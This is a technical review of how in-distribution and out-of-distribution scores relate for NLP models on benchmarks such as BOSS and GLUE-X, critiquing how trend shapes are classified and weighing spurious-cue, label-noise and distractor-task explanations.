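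Label imbalance has a different effect here than in toxicity detection. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about a third, whichever answer it is. Switching to a different answer moves the model's point up or down at the left edge of the plot but hardly moves it sideways. For example, T5-3B scored 35.4 on MNLI without fine-tuning and 33.2 after 5-shot fine-tuning, while its WANLI score rose from 37.2 to 47.6 and its ContractNLI score fell from 46.3 to 11.2.

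A change of favourite answer therefore cannot produce a whole V, but it can put a tall column of points at the left edge. A line fitted through that column and the weak models to its right could fall steeply just because the column starts high. Yuan and colleagues found steep falling arms on exactly these two sets, ContractNLI and WANLI, and a shallow one on ANLI, where T5-3B's two scores were 33.5 and 34.9. This evidence is circumstantial and does not bear on the rising arms.

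### Removed points and fitted pieces

Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand "to make the fitting results clearer", but they do not report how many points they removed or any statistic for how well the lines fit. Neither omission is unusual in a benchmark paper, but both matter when the shape is the main finding.

Removing a few outliers can make a correlation much stronger. In GLUE-X's MRPC scores, the two models farthest from the fitted line are T5-small, which does far better on the OOD sets than its ID score suggests, and ELECTRA-base, which does far worse. Leaving out these two of the 19 models raises the correlation, calculated from the published tables, from 0.60 to 0.75. Someone removing outliers by eye would have good reason to drop both. This can also sharpen a bend, because a person who expects a V will see the points between its arms as outliers.

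Fitting two straight pieces can also mislead, because two pieces can follow almost any smooth curve. For example, the illustrative probit line from the start of this section, with slope 1 and intercept −1.3, has no turning point. On plain percentages, a single straight line fitted to its OOD accuracy at every fifth percentage point of ID accuracy from 50 to 95 has an R² of 0.92. Two joined pieces fitted to the same ten points have an R² of 0.995, with a turning point at an ID accuracy of about 82 percent. Mania and Sra found the same ambiguity with real ImageNet models, which two pieces fit about as well as one probit line.

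### What a sound classification would require

Most of the fixes need no new training, only each model's confusion matrix. Researchers can use it to calculate balanced accuracy for the toxicity and inference tasks and to see how often the barely trained models repeat one label. For entity recognition and question answering, where F1 has no obvious scale, they can plot the results in both percentages and probits and report a type of pattern only if it appears in both plots.

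Choosing between a line and a bend calls for a test that charges for extra flexibility. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared vertical distances from the fitted curve, and k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust. The lower value wins. A straight line has k = 2. Two joined pieces have k = 4, for two slopes, the position of the turning point and the height there. A fair comparison would include the probit line as a third candidate, with all errors measured in percentage points of OOD score.

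Suppose a turning point reduces RSS by 15 percent. With 100 independent points, the first term falls by 16.3 and the second rises by 9.2, so the curve with the bend is selected. But many of BOSS's points come from the same training runs. If the 100 points hold only as much information as 20 independent ones, the first term falls by 3.3 and the second rises by 6.0, so the straight line is selected. The standard penalty is also only approximate when the position of the turning point is estimated. A safer method is to resample whole training runs with replacement, refit the curves each time, and count how often each shape is selected. The rule for removing outliers should be fixed beforehand, and results should be shown both with and without them.

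Individual points also need intervals. Miller and colleagues drew a 95 percent interval around every model in their image plots. The table gives approximate margins of error for six BOSS test sets, calculated from the sets' published sizes and the fully trained models' scores.

| OOD test set | Examples | Accuracy | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil | 823 | 57.5 | ±3.4 |
| ToxiGen | 940 | 68.8 | ±3.0 |
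| ContractNLI | 2,091 | 37.1 | ±2.1 |
| ANLI | 3,200 | 36.2 | ±1.7 |
| WANLI | 5,000 | 63.3 | ±1.3 |
| Implicit Hate | 21,480 | 63.8 | ±0.6 |

Balanced accuracy can widen these margins. If only about 165 of AdvCivil's comments are benign, as its inferred label mix implies, the margin for a model near 50 percent is about 4.3 points, because half the score depends on those few comments. That is small compared with the 60-point fall across the whole plot but large compared with the differences between well-trained models. To support a V shape, the resampled fits should slope down on the left and up on the right in nearly every draw. This is a demanding test on ANLI, where the left arm drops by about five points at most.

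## Which properties of the task and the shift go with each shape?

A company that has to guess the shape of its plot would prefer to do so before labeling any tweets. It can easily measure some properties of a dataset pair, such as how similar the two sets of texts are. If one property reliably occurred with lines and another with bends, the company could use them to guess the shape. The shapes that Yuan and colleagues published allow a first test of this, although better measurement might change some of those shapes.

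### Measuring a shift

Yuan and colleagues compared datasets by the average meaning of their texts. They averaged the SimCSE embeddings within each dataset to get its centroid, then multiplied the cosine similarity between two centroids by 100. A score of 100 means the centroids point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Averaging hides how spread out a dataset is. Suppose half the texts in dataset A lie at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), while every text in dataset B lies at (1, 0). Both centroids are (1, 0), so the similarity is 100, even though the datasets share no texts.

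Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Yang and colleagues computed for GLUE-X, avoids this problem by comparing individual texts:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

The function k is large for two texts that lie close together. With k = exp(−distance²/2), the example gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.36, whereas two identical datasets would give 0. Yang and colleagues also measured word overlap, which captures surface resemblance between the texts. They report that OOD losses grow with the distance between datasets.

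Another measure is the drop, which is the ID score minus the OOD score of a model trained on the ID data. It requires labelled OOD data, so it is not available in advance. It also isn't independent of the shape, because it is the vertical distance to the diagonal at the right-hand end of the ID-OOD plot.

### The 15 BOSS pairs

The table lists the BOSS pairs from most to least similar. The length column gives the average length of the OOD texts divided by that of the ID test texts, counting only premises for inference and only passages for question answering.

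| Dataset pair | Similarity | OOD score | Drop | Length | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to AdversarialQA | 96.29 | 51.19 | 42.0 | 0.93 | Type II |
| Civil Comments to AdvCivil | 95.17 | 57.47 | 29.7 | 1.38 | Inverse |
| MNLI to WANLI | 85.23 | 63.32 | 26.1 | 0.91 | V |
| Few-NERD to CoNLL | 73.76 | 69.10 | 10.8 | 0.55 | Line |
| SQuAD to SearchQA | 69.22 | 37.47 | 55.7 | 5.19 | Type II |
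| Civil Comments to Implicit Hate | 69.05 | 63.77 | 23.4 | 0.33 | Line |
| Civil Comments to ToxiGen | 62.09 | 68.83 | 18.3 | 0.36 | Line |
| Amazon to DynaSent | 57.30 | 47.38 | 43.6 | 0.25 | Line |
| SQuAD to NewsQA | 51.98 | 63.77 | 29.4 | 3.97 | Type II |
| Few-NERD to WNUT | 45.74 | 45.45 | 34.4 | 0.74 | Line |
| Few-NERD to E-NER | 42.29 | 48.01 | 31.9 | 1.41 | Line |
| Amazon to SST | 33.70 | 75.16 | 15.8 | 0.34 | Line |
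| Amazon to SemEval | 24.74 | 49.90 | 41.0 | 0.36 | Line |
| MNLI to ANLI | 16.27 | 36.19 | 53.2 | 2.82 | V |
| MNLI to ContractNLI | 3.62 | 37.06 | 52.3 | 88.7 | V |

The similarity between a test set and its training set does not determine the shape. ContractNLI is the least similar and WANLI is the third most similar, yet both give a V. SearchQA and Implicit Hate have almost the same similarity, but one gives a bend and the other a line.

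The inference scores also reflect only part of the task, because Yuan and colleagues embedded the premises but not the hypotheses. A high score means that the premises cover similar material, but it doesn't measure whether the hypotheses relate to them in a similar way, which is what the model has to judge. For inference, Yuan and colleagues used a different version of SimCSE, because the usual one was trained on inference data. A score of 16 for ANLI is therefore not comparable with a score of 25 for SemEval.

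Similarity is a poor guide even to how well a model will do. Yuan and colleagues compared seven question-answering datasets with SQuAD. The model scored highest on SQuAD Shifts, the least similar of the seven (similarity 42.83), and second lowest on AdversarialQA, the most similar because its questions are about SQuAD passages. Across all seven, the Spearman correlation between similarity and score is −0.29, so if anything the model did slightly worse on more similar datasets.

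The size of the performance drop separates the shapes a little better. The four smallest drops all occur with lines, and the three largest with other shapes. The drops between 26 and 44 points include four lines, a V, an inverse correlation and two slow-then-fast curves. NewsQA, AdvCivil and E-NER have drops within three points of one another but three different shapes.

The task predicts the shape much better than either measure does. Assigning each task its usual shape is correct for 14 of the 15 pairs, all but AdvCivil, whereas guessing "line" every time is correct for eight.

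### Why 14 out of 15 is weak evidence

BOSS has one training set per task, so these pairs cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the training set. The task rule also assigns a shape to each of the five tasks, and all five shapes were read from the plots. Testing the rule would require predicting the shape for a new training set.

The preference for large drops also prevents a test of whether mild shifts give straight lines in every task, as the straight-line view implies. It leaves no inference or question-answering pair with a drop under 26 points. The excluded candidates include SNLI, on which the MNLI model scored 87.3, and SQuAD Shifts.

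Besides MNLI, GLUE-X includes two inference tasks with their own training sets: QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE, a small entailment dataset. The correlation between ID and OOD scores, calculated from the published tables, is 0.92 for QNLI and 0.95 for RTE, not far below the figure for MNLI. Inference tasks can therefore give a fairly straight line with different training sets, at least among finished models.

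### Does the severity of the shift order the shapes?

Teney and colleagues propose what they call an informal ordering of the shapes by the size of the shift. With a small shift, most of the features a model learns remain useful, and the plot is a rising line. With a larger shift, more features become misleading, and the plot can become a vertical line, a cloud or an inverse correlation. With an extreme shift, almost nothing transfers, and the points lie along a flat line at low OOD accuracy.

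The BOSS pairs fit this ordering only loosely. The pairs with the smallest drops do have linear patterns, but so do DynaSent and SemEval, with drops of over 40 points, while AdvCivil has an inverse correlation with a drop of 30 points. SearchQA has the largest drop, yet its OOD scores still rise with ID scores. The ordering also doesn't account for a V-shaped pattern or a slow-then-fast rise.

GLUE-X covers a wider range of drops. The table gives the average drop and the correlation for each of the benchmark's eight tasks, calculated from the published scores of the 19 fine-tuned models.

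| Training set | Task | Average drop | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| RTE | Entailment | 7.4 | 0.95 |
| STS-B | Similarity of meaning | 12.3 | 0.95 |
| MNLI | Inference | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| QNLI | Question and answer | 13.5 | 0.92 |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 20.5 | 0.71 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 25.6 | 0.60 |
| CoLA | Grammar | 40.3 | 0.88 |

For drops between 12 and 26 points, the correlation weakens as the shift gets harsher, as the ordering predicts. The grammar task is an exception. It has by far the largest drop but a correlation of 0.88, though its drop is measured in Matthews correlation rather than accuracy. The trend is also fairly loose where the drop is smallest, mainly because GPT-2 falls five points below the sentiment line. None of the eight correlations is negative.

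One reason for this loose fit is that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, as Sanyal and colleagues show for a linear classifier. In their theory, the properties of the ID and OOD data are not enough to break the line. The classifier must also put weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label, and the average shift must run against those weights. Suppose the weights on two nuisance features are 0.2 and −0.1. A shift that moves the features by −1 and +1 lowers the classifier's weighted sum by 0.3, while the opposite shift raises it by 0.3, even though any measure of distance gives the same value for both.

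Teney and colleagues suggest refining their ordering with two separate axes, diversity shift (the OOD data contain features that the ID data lack) and correlation shift (the same features go with different labels). Nobody has measured either for the BOSS pairs. ContractNLI, with its very long legal documents, looks like a case of diversity shift. WANLI's premises resemble MNLI's, so its difficulty more likely comes from correlation shift. If so, two different kinds of shift produced the same V.

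### Collection method, length and labels

The four adversarial test sets in BOSS, which were designed to fool models, have four different shapes. DynaSent gives a line, AdversarialQA a slow-then-fast rise, ANLI a V and AdvCivil an inverse correlation. Test sets with text written by GPT-3 also differ in shape, since ToxiGen gives a line and WANLI a V.

The ratio of OOD to ID text length separates the lines from the other shapes surprisingly well. It is below 0.8 for every line except E-NER (seven of eight) and above 0.8 for all seven of the other shapes. This rule also classifies AdvCivil correctly, unlike the task rule, because the attack made the comments longer by adding distracting sentences. However, it does not distinguish a V from a slow-then-fast rise.

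Length and shape both cluster by task, so the 15 pairs are not independent. For example, the texts in all three sentiment test sets are much shorter than Amazon reviews. If the pairs were independent, a cut-off that gets at least 14 of them right would turn up in about one of every 215 random orderings. The rule also does badly outside BOSS. The SQuAD Shifts passages are 1.12 times as long as SQuAD's, so the rule predicts that they will not give a line, but Miller, Krauth and colleagues found lines on all four of those test sets. The flat trend from SST-2 to IMDb fits the rule better. Length is worth testing on its own, for instance by cutting the same IMDb reviews to one, three and ten sentences.

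Label definitions may also differ between datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song et al., 2023) separates changes in the input text from changes in the output labels. In entity recognition, for instance, the labels cover people and places in news articles but chemicals and symptoms in biomedical text. BOSS's entity datasets needed the most relabelling. In E-NER, all legal entities count as "miscellaneous", and Yuan and colleagues merged several of WNUT's types into broader ones. Yet entity recognition shows the clearest linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in the benchmark.

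A simple calculation shows why different definitions need not bend a trend. Imagine a two-label task in which the OOD annotators, following their own definition, give the opposite label to 20 percent of the examples. If a model would be right on a share a of the OOD examples under the original definition, and is equally accurate on the relabelled ones, its measured OOD accuracy is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

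The relationship is still a straight line, but its slope has fallen to 0.6. A similar difference in labeling could contribute to the shallow line on Implicit Hate, which counts only hate speech as toxic, while Civil Comments also counts ordinary insults. The line would slope downward only if the annotators disagreed on more than half the examples.

The share of each label in the test set is a stronger candidate explanation for the toxicity results, since a change in how often models answer "benign" could produce both the rising and the falling lines. It does not explain why inference and question answering differ from the other tasks.

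### Predicting the size of the loss

Much more research has tried to predict how far a model's score will fall than what shape the plot will have. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, show why the size of the fall is easy to misread. In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, and one trained on C would score 70 on C. The usual measure, which they call the source drop, is 15 points in both cases. The target drop, which compares the model with one trained on the target domain, is 5 points on B and −5 on C. The model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C, so C is a hard domain.

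source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

For B this is 15 = 5 + 10, and for C it is 15 = −5 + 20.

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark to measure both drops. It covers seven tasks, and every domain has enough labelled data to serve as both source and target. Across more than 14,000 shifts, the source drop mostly reflected difficulty. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty explained 83 percent of the variation in source drops in inference, 75 percent in question answering and 34 percent in sentiment analysis.

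They also tested whether the distance between domains predicted the drop. They measured distance with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two sets of texts and is zero if the frequencies are identical. The table shows the divergence's average rank correlation with the two drops for fine-tuned models.

| Task | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
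|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Word frequencies help predict how much performance drops in sentiment analysis, but they barely help in inference and question answering, the two tasks where BOSS reports bends and Vs. This is partly because performance dropped little in those tasks. The large models lost only about 1.5 points on average when they moved between the five MNLI genres used as inference domains, and less than half a point between the SQuAD topics used for question answering. Calderon and colleagues note that the correlations are stronger where the drops are larger.

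Their results also change how to read the drop column for BOSS. Yuan and colleagues selected datasets by source drop, so the 53-point drop on ANLI may reflect ANLI's difficulty as much as its distance from MNLI. Twelve of the 15 OOD sets come with training data, so researchers could compute the target drop for those 12.

Studies from 2024 found more encouraging results in other settings. In summarisation, *Word Matters* (2024) reports that performance rises linearly with word overlap between domains, after accounting for how difficult each dataset is to learn. It uses this relationship to roughly predict performance on unseen domains. For translation, *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) finds domain similarity important in all three of its rankings of predictors. When the domains are close, however, scores vary widely because other factors, such as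 the language and the amount of fine-tuning data, matter more.

The third study, *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024), ranked four datasets by their similarity to SQuAD and found that ranking them by BERT's F1 gave the same order. Two unrelated rankings of four datasets would be identical one time in 24, and the larger set of BOSS candidates shows no such match. The two studies used different similarity measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

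These methods estimate one model's out-of-distribution score. They don't predict the shape, which depends on how that score changes as in-distribution performance improves. For example, a company might estimate that its best model will score about 50 percent on tweets, but a model with a lower in-distribution score could still get 35 or 60 percent.

Checking how often models agree on unlabelled data comes closer to predicting a shape. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that accuracy on SearchQA does not follow a line, which supports BOSS's finding of a sharp bend there. But agreement rates can only indicate that a line is unlikely. They can't be used to identify which property of the data is responsible.

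### An experiment to separate the task from the shift

The design that Calderon and colleagues used to study performance drops would also work for studying shapes. Natural language inference is a good place to start, because MNLI, SNLI, ANLI and WANLI all have the same three labels and more than 100,000 training examples each. A team could fine-tune the same collection of models on 100,000 examples from each dataset and test every model on all four. This would cover 12 pairs of different training and test datasets with only four collections to train, and the extra testing would take little compute. The results could help distinguish between the possible explanations, which make different predictions.

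| If the shape depends on | The 12 plots should show |
|---|---|
| The task | A V in every plot |
| The training set | The same shape on all three OOD sets for a given training set |
| The test set | The same shape on a given OOD set, whichever training set the models used |
| The particular pair | No consistent shape by training set or by test set |

The design includes each pair in both directions. Cosine similarity, MMD and Jensen-Shannon divergence are symmetric, so they give the same value for MNLI to ANLI as for ANLI to MNLI. If one direction gives a V and the other a line, none of these measures can determine the shape. Training on every dataset also provides the scores needed to calculate the target drop.

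Experiments on natural language inference alone cannot show whether other tasks behave differently. The team could apply the same plan to question answering with SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which already exist in a common format and would give 30 train-test pairs. For sentiment, Amazon, Yelp and DynaSent would give six. DeBERTa can handle all three tasks, so the team could use the same models and vary them in the same ways throughout, which BOSS did not do. The team should keep the mild shifts, such as SNLI to MNLI and SQuAD to SQuAD Shifts, and set the rules for classifying shapes before training begins.

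A much smaller version would still be informative. If the inference task alone determines the shape, models trained on SNLI and tested on ANLI should produce a V. A clear rising line would rule this out, provided the collection includes barely trained models.

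## Can misleading cues explain bends and reversals?

Yuan and colleagues attribute all their exceptions to the straight line to spurious cues. The best-known cue in MNLI is word overlap. For example, the premise "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails the hypothesis "The doctor mentioned the manager", and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Many overlapping pairs in MNLI are entailments, so a model can score well by noticing shared words. The same shortcut fails on the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists", because the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

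Under the proposed mechanism, a model's predictions are close to random at the start of training. It soon learns the cue, which is simple and fits most of the training examples, and its ID score climbs quickly. It takes much longer to learn something like the real rule, because few training examples contradict the cue. During training, its OOD score depends on how well the cue works in the other dataset.

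### A toy model

Take an invented task with two equally common labels. A model applies the real rule to a share t of the examples. On the rest it follows the cue with probability s and otherwise guesses. If the cue gives the right label for a share c of the examples and the rule for a share u, then

accuracy = t·u + (1 − t)[s·c + (1 − s)/2]

On the ID data, the cue is right 90 percent of the time (c = 0.9) and the rule is always right (u = 1). Training first raises s from 0 to 1 and then raises t from 0 to 0.5. The table gives accuracies for three OOD sets.

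| Stage | ID | OOD, c = 0.3, u = 1 | OOD, c = 0.5, u = 1 | OOD, c = 0.7, u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (s = 0, t = 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cue only (s = 1, t = 0) | 90 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Cue and half the rule (s = 1, t = 0.5) | 95 | 65 | 75 | 70 |

When the cue misleads, OOD accuracy falls and then rises, so the plot is V-shaped. When the cue is useless, OOD accuracy stays flat and then climbs, an extreme form of the slow-then-fast rise. When the rule transfers no better than the cue, OOD accuracy levels off. If training stops before t starts to rise, the plot for the first OOD set shows only the fall, from 50 percent to 30 percent.

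The toy model can also give a straight rising line. For each point of ID accuracy gained, OOD accuracy changes by (c − 0.5)/0.4 points while the model learns the cue and by (u − c)/0.1 points while it learns the rule. These slopes are equal when c = 0.8u + 0.1. For example, u = 0.8 and c = 0.74 give a slope of 0.6. An OOD set would have these values if its annotators gave the opposite label to a random fifth of the examples.

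A misleading cue produces a V only if models learn it well before they learn the rule. If s and t instead rise together, with t always half of s, OOD accuracy never falls on the set where c = 0.3. Halfway through, the model has an ID accuracy of 77.5 and an OOD accuracy of 55, and it ends at 95 and 65, as before.

The toy model can reproduce most of the shapes in the BOSS plots because c and u can vary for every OOD set. A good match is therefore weak evidence unless someone measures the cue. The model's turning point is harder to fit after the fact, because the cue's reliability on the ID data fixes it at 90 percent ID accuracy. If a single cue explains the three inference plots in BOSS, all three should turn at the same MNLI accuracy.

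### Models that learn the exceptions late

For the slow-then-fast rise, Yuan and colleagues rely on *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, in which Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs on two tasks. They used HANS, where word overlap does not predict the label, to test the models trained on MNLI. They tested the models trained on the paraphrase dataset QQP with PAWS, whose pairs use the same words in a different order and often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

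BERT's accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues also tracked the MNLI pairs that contradict the cue, which are non-entailments with at least 80 percent of the hypothesis words in the premise. Accuracy on those pairs stopped improving around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs. This is good evidence that models learn the exceptions to a cue late.

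It is weaker evidence that OOD accuracy falls earlier, while the model picks up the cue. Tu and colleagues show scores after each full epoch, and such a fall could be over by the end of the first epoch. Yuan and colleagues scored their models ten times within the first epoch. A rise in HANS accuracy after MNLI accuracy has settled would also appear as a nearly vertical line on an ID-OOD plot.

The final scores are more informative, and Tu and colleagues publish enough of them to draw two small ID-OOD plots.

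| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM, also without pretraining | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base, earlier studies | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
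| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

OOD accuracy on HANS stays at chance while ID accuracy on MNLI rises by ten points. HANS accuracy then rises by almost 15 points over the last five points of MNLI accuracy. The overlap cue gives the correct label for half the HANS pairs, so this is the toy model's c = 0.5 case. The bend remains on the probit scale, where the slope is close to zero between the two models without pretraining and about 1.9 between the longer-trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-large.

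From QQP to PAWS, the scores form a rough V, falling from 40.6 to 33.5 and then rising to 42.6. RoBERTa-large does not fit this pattern, but its PAWS score also varied a great deal between runs. Scores below 50 on a two-label task suggest that the cue is wrong for most of the pairs, which is the condition under which the toy model produces a V.

These patterns fit the mechanism surprisingly well, but they come from only seven models, and every model at the left end lacks pretraining, so pretraining alone could explain the rise. The PAWS set also has only 677 pairs, so each score on it has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

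Experiments that change the training data give better evidence. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and only 727 of them are non-entailment pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap. After they removed 6.4 percent, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. For paraphrase, they trained BERT on several related datasets at once, which raised its PAWS accuracy to 45.9. Deleting 228 counterexamples from QQP then lowered it to 38.2, compared with 44.3 after deleting 228 random pairs. The ID score was 91.3 in all three cases.

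So a few hundred examples can decide whether the rising arm appears. What the models learn late also may not be "the real rule". HANS has three kinds of misleading pair, and 85 percent of the 727 MNLI counterexamples belong to a single kind. BERT-base scored 75.8 on that kind and 59.1 and 52.7 on the other two. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise from the exceptions in their training data and do not extrapolate to patterns absent from that data. If they are right, u differs for every kind of exception, and even a well-trained model would show no rising arm on an OOD set full of unfamiliar exceptions.

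### Distractor tasks

Yuan and colleagues cite *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) for the V shape. The paper revisits the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested four versions of Google's PaLM model, with between 1 billion and 540 billion parameters, on the 11 winning tasks. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

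Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task". In their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task and so answer wrongly, and large models ignore it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the same first two stages and a possible third, in which performance recovers. For natural language inference, Yuan and colleagues take the distractor to be word overlap or a similar cue.

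Wei and colleagues call their account a speculative hypothesis and say they did not investigate it experimentally. They also doubt that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would settle the matter, since doing it well might help with the true task as well as compete with it. This concern applies to natural language inference, because a model probably has to match words between two sentences before it can judge how they relate. Their results are also less similar to BOSS than the shared shape suggests, because their plots have model size on the horizontal axis, the models were not fine-tuned on a particular ID dataset, and each U-shaped curve has only four points.

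A direct test exists for a neighbouring problem. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, built two-choice questions with a negation in them, such as "Child does not want?" with the choices "love" and "marriage". A model that overlooks the "not" picks "love" and is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured two skills separately, answering the original question and telling a negated question from its original, and combined them:

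accuracy on negated questions = q·n + (1 − q)(1 − n)

Here, q is accuracy on the original questions, and n is the probability that the model treats the negated question differently. They get n by rescaling accuracy on the telling-apart test so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 100 percent becomes 1.

The table applies the formula to their published scores for five models from OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series, weakest first.

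| Model | Original questions | Telling negated from original | Formula gives | Actual score on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

For davinci, n is 0.02 and the formula gives 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.98, or about 14 percent. The formula puts the fall and the recovery in the right places but makes both too large, by 17 points at the bottom and 29 at the first step of the recovery. With 100 questions per score, chance cannot explain errors of that size. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the formula to explain the shape of the trend, not to predict exact scores, and it does explain the shape. It also shows that a model can pass a test of a skill and still fail to use the skill when another task requires it.

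Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to an ID-OOD plot. They took movie-review sentences from SST-2 and added to each a statement of what it suggests about the film. They used a negated version for a small share of the sentences, then trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on the result. The table shows how accuracy on negated statements changes as model size increases.

| Share of negated training examples | One epoch | Three epochs |
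|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | Falls | Falls, then rises |
| 0.1 percent | Falls, then rises | Rises |
| 1 percent | Rises | Not reported |

Accuracy on ordinary statements always rose with model size, so ordering the models by that accuracy instead would give the same shapes. Changing only the number of counterexamples and the length of training shifted the trend from falling to U-shaped to rising, in the order the mechanism predicts. This is the strongest experimental support for the mechanism. However, the cue was artificial, and these models had to learn a single word, whereas BOSS's models have to learn inference.

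### Why a cue can lower OOD performance

Teney and colleagues, whose experiments found reversals within single networks, also prove that a trade-off between ID and OOD performance can arise in linear regression. They assume that the target depends on invariant features in the same way in the ID and OOD data. Each spurious feature is a copy of the target with noise added, and the amount of noise differs between the two datasets. Under these assumptions, adding one more spurious feature to the model always lowers its ID error, and it raises the OOD error if the noise level changes enough between the datasets.

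A small case shows how much is enough. Let y = x + e, where x is the invariant feature and the error e has variance 1. The spurious feature is z = y + α × noise, where the noise also has variance 1. A model that uses only x has a squared error of 1 on both datasets. Suppose α is 0.5 in the ID data. The best ID model is then 0.2x + 0.8z, which cuts the ID error to 0.2. On other data its error is

0.2² + 0.8² × α²

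With α = 2 the error is 2.6, far worse than the error without the spurious feature. With α = 1 it is 0.68, so the feature still helps. The errors with and without the feature are equal when α is about 1.22.

The cue never reverses in this example, since z still goes up with y in the OOD data. The harm comes from how much weight the model has shifted from x to z. In the toy model, by contrast, OOD accuracy can fall early only if the cue is wrong more than half the time, because models there start from guessing and have no reliable feature to neglect. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears either when cues reverse in the OOD data or when their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

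Teney and colleagues' theorem explains a falling trend among models that differ in how many cues they use. It doesn't cover the order in which models learn features, so it can't explain a V-shaped trend without an added assumption, such as the stages in the toy model.

### Label noise and memorisation

Spurious cues may not be enough by themselves. Sanyal and colleagues changed the cue and the share of wrong labels independently, using satellite images in which the region of the world predicted the label 90 percent of the time. For models that fitted their training data perfectly, the results were:

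| Cue in training data | Wrong labels in training data | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Rise together |
| Yes | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| No | Yes | Almost unrelated |

They saw the same on coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour was the cue. The trend rose when few labels were wrong and fell when many were.

They argue that the genuine features of an image cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that fits every label has to use irrelevant features to memorise the wrong ones. Each irrelevant feature gets only a little weight, but the effects of a shift in the data can add up across all of them. If 100 such features each have a weight of 0.1 and each shifts by 0.25 in the harmful direction, a linear classifier's weighted sum falls by 2.5. The classifier then misclassifies any example whose sum was below 2.5. More training data brings more wrong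 labels to memorise, so in their simulations larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

Those simulations favour the effect because Sanyal and colleagues chose the direction of the shift after training, so that it opposed the classifier's own weights, much as an adversary would. When they turned the shift until it was nearly unrelated to the weights, the rising line returned. The satellite images do not have this weakness, since their OOD set consists of later photographs, but half of their training labels were wrong, far more than one would expect in a curated language dataset.

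Memorisation also happens too late in training to explain the BOSS results. If it were the cause, OOD accuracy would rise first and fall afterwards, as in the peaks that Teney and colleagues found on tumour images. In the V-shaped inference pattern, OOD accuracy falls first, among models that have barely begun to learn MNLI. On AdvCivil, the fall begins at an ID accuracy of about 10 percent, where no model has memorised anything.

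### Testing the explanation on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues offer the mechanism as a conjecture. They write that the slow-then-fast trend "may be attributed" to late learning of the task, and that the fall on AdvCivil "may stem from" reliance on cues. They did not measure how much each model relied on cues. The evidence they cite for question answering comes from work on natural language inference and paraphrase, and their own plots for natural language inference have a different shape.

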